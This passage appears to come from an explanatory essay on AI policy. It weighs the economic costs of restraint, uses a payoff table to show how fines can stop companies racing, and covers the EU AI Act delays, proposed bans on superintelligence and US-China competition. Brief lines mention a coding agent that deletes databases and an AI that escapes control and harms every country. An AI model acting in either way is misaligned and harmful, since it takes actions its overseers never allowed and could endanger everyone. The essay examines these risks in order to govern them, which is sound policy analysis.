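Suppose a catastrophe would do damage worth 100 years of current output. Restraint would pay for itself up to 2045 if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The figure of 100 years is invented, and people who think AI could kill everyone would choose a much higher one. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible would find even the lower cost too high.

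Aguirre expects the losses from such a limit to be modest, because human scientists using AI tools could deliver most of what people want. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback, but argues that people can still build more powerful systems later if they wait, and may not get another chance if they rush. This is a good argument for those who will live long enough to benefit, but a weaker one for someone who is seriously ill now.

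### Does a common rule remove the penalty for restraint?

Two companies are each deciding whether to keep a costly limit on their AI. The table shows invented profits for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps the limit** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company drops it** | 5 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 2 more by dropping the limit. So both drop it and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it. A law can change this if breaking it costs more than 2 on average. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must be more than 4.

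Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the danger of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that even worried developers fear slowing down because competitors could get ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor think such races are a long-standing problem that regulation can solve. American meatpackers and steamboat owners once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the costs.

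The remedy works only once the law is in force. The European Union's AI Act places duties, including human oversight, on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Many of these were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The technical standards that companies needed were also late, so the delay doesn't prove that Europe was afraid of falling behind. But a firm that had paid to comply early gained nothing over one that had waited. Aguirre objects that the Act does not treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk or prevent anyone from developing it.

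A national law can also cover foreign companies that want to sell in the country. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), issued during September's UN General Assembly, urges every country to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements, to license AI systems before development and release, and to halt AI that improves itself. Shutting out unsafe products protects law-abiding companies in their home market but does not help them sell abroad, and a developer can move to another country. California could keep Waymo off its freeways because the cars were in California, but a coding agent can work for a Californian customer from a data centre almost anywhere.

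Competition with China is one of President Trump's main objections to tighter AI rules. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that he argues further restrictions could harm American competitiveness. At the UN he rejected any international scheme to govern AI and said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Reuters reported that by early November he was saying he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

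Aguirre answers that neither country benefits from an AI that nobody controls. If both governments believed this, each would hold back for its own sake, and a treaty would only have to reassure each about the other. The argument is harder to make to a government that believes it could control the system and that its rival would get there first. Narayanan replies to such governments that there is no finish line, because the economic gains will come from decades of gradual adoption, not from reaching some level of ability first. But in the median simulation of Sytsma's model, agents beginning to multiply themselves a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's output.

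Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries will race to use AI carelessly, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison fits a hospital's AI system or a coding agent that deletes databases, but not military AI, which they deliberately leave out, or an AI that escapes control altogether and harms every country.

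A common rule can remove the penalty for falling behind a rival if inspectors can catch those who break it, but all countries would still give up growth. That lost growth is the only cost in Sytsma's model, which has no rival countries. A government that expected Agent World's growth and little danger would prefer that no country held back, so it would have no reason to sign an agreement.

Some governments want a rule. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a bill that a British member of parliament introduced the same month to prohibit superintelligence in Britain and seek a worldwide ban. The bill from Sanders and Casar would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls. But Aguirre's plan depends on the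 countries that make or buy the most advanced chips, above all the United States and China.

Those countries would also have to keep agreeing, because the inspection agency would need to lower the caps as algorithms improved, and each reduction would ban systems that had been legal the year before. Limits on an agent's authority might be easier to sustain. The tests of CaMeL described earlier suggest that some of these limits may sacrifice less usefulness as AI improves, while a cap on computing sacrifices more.
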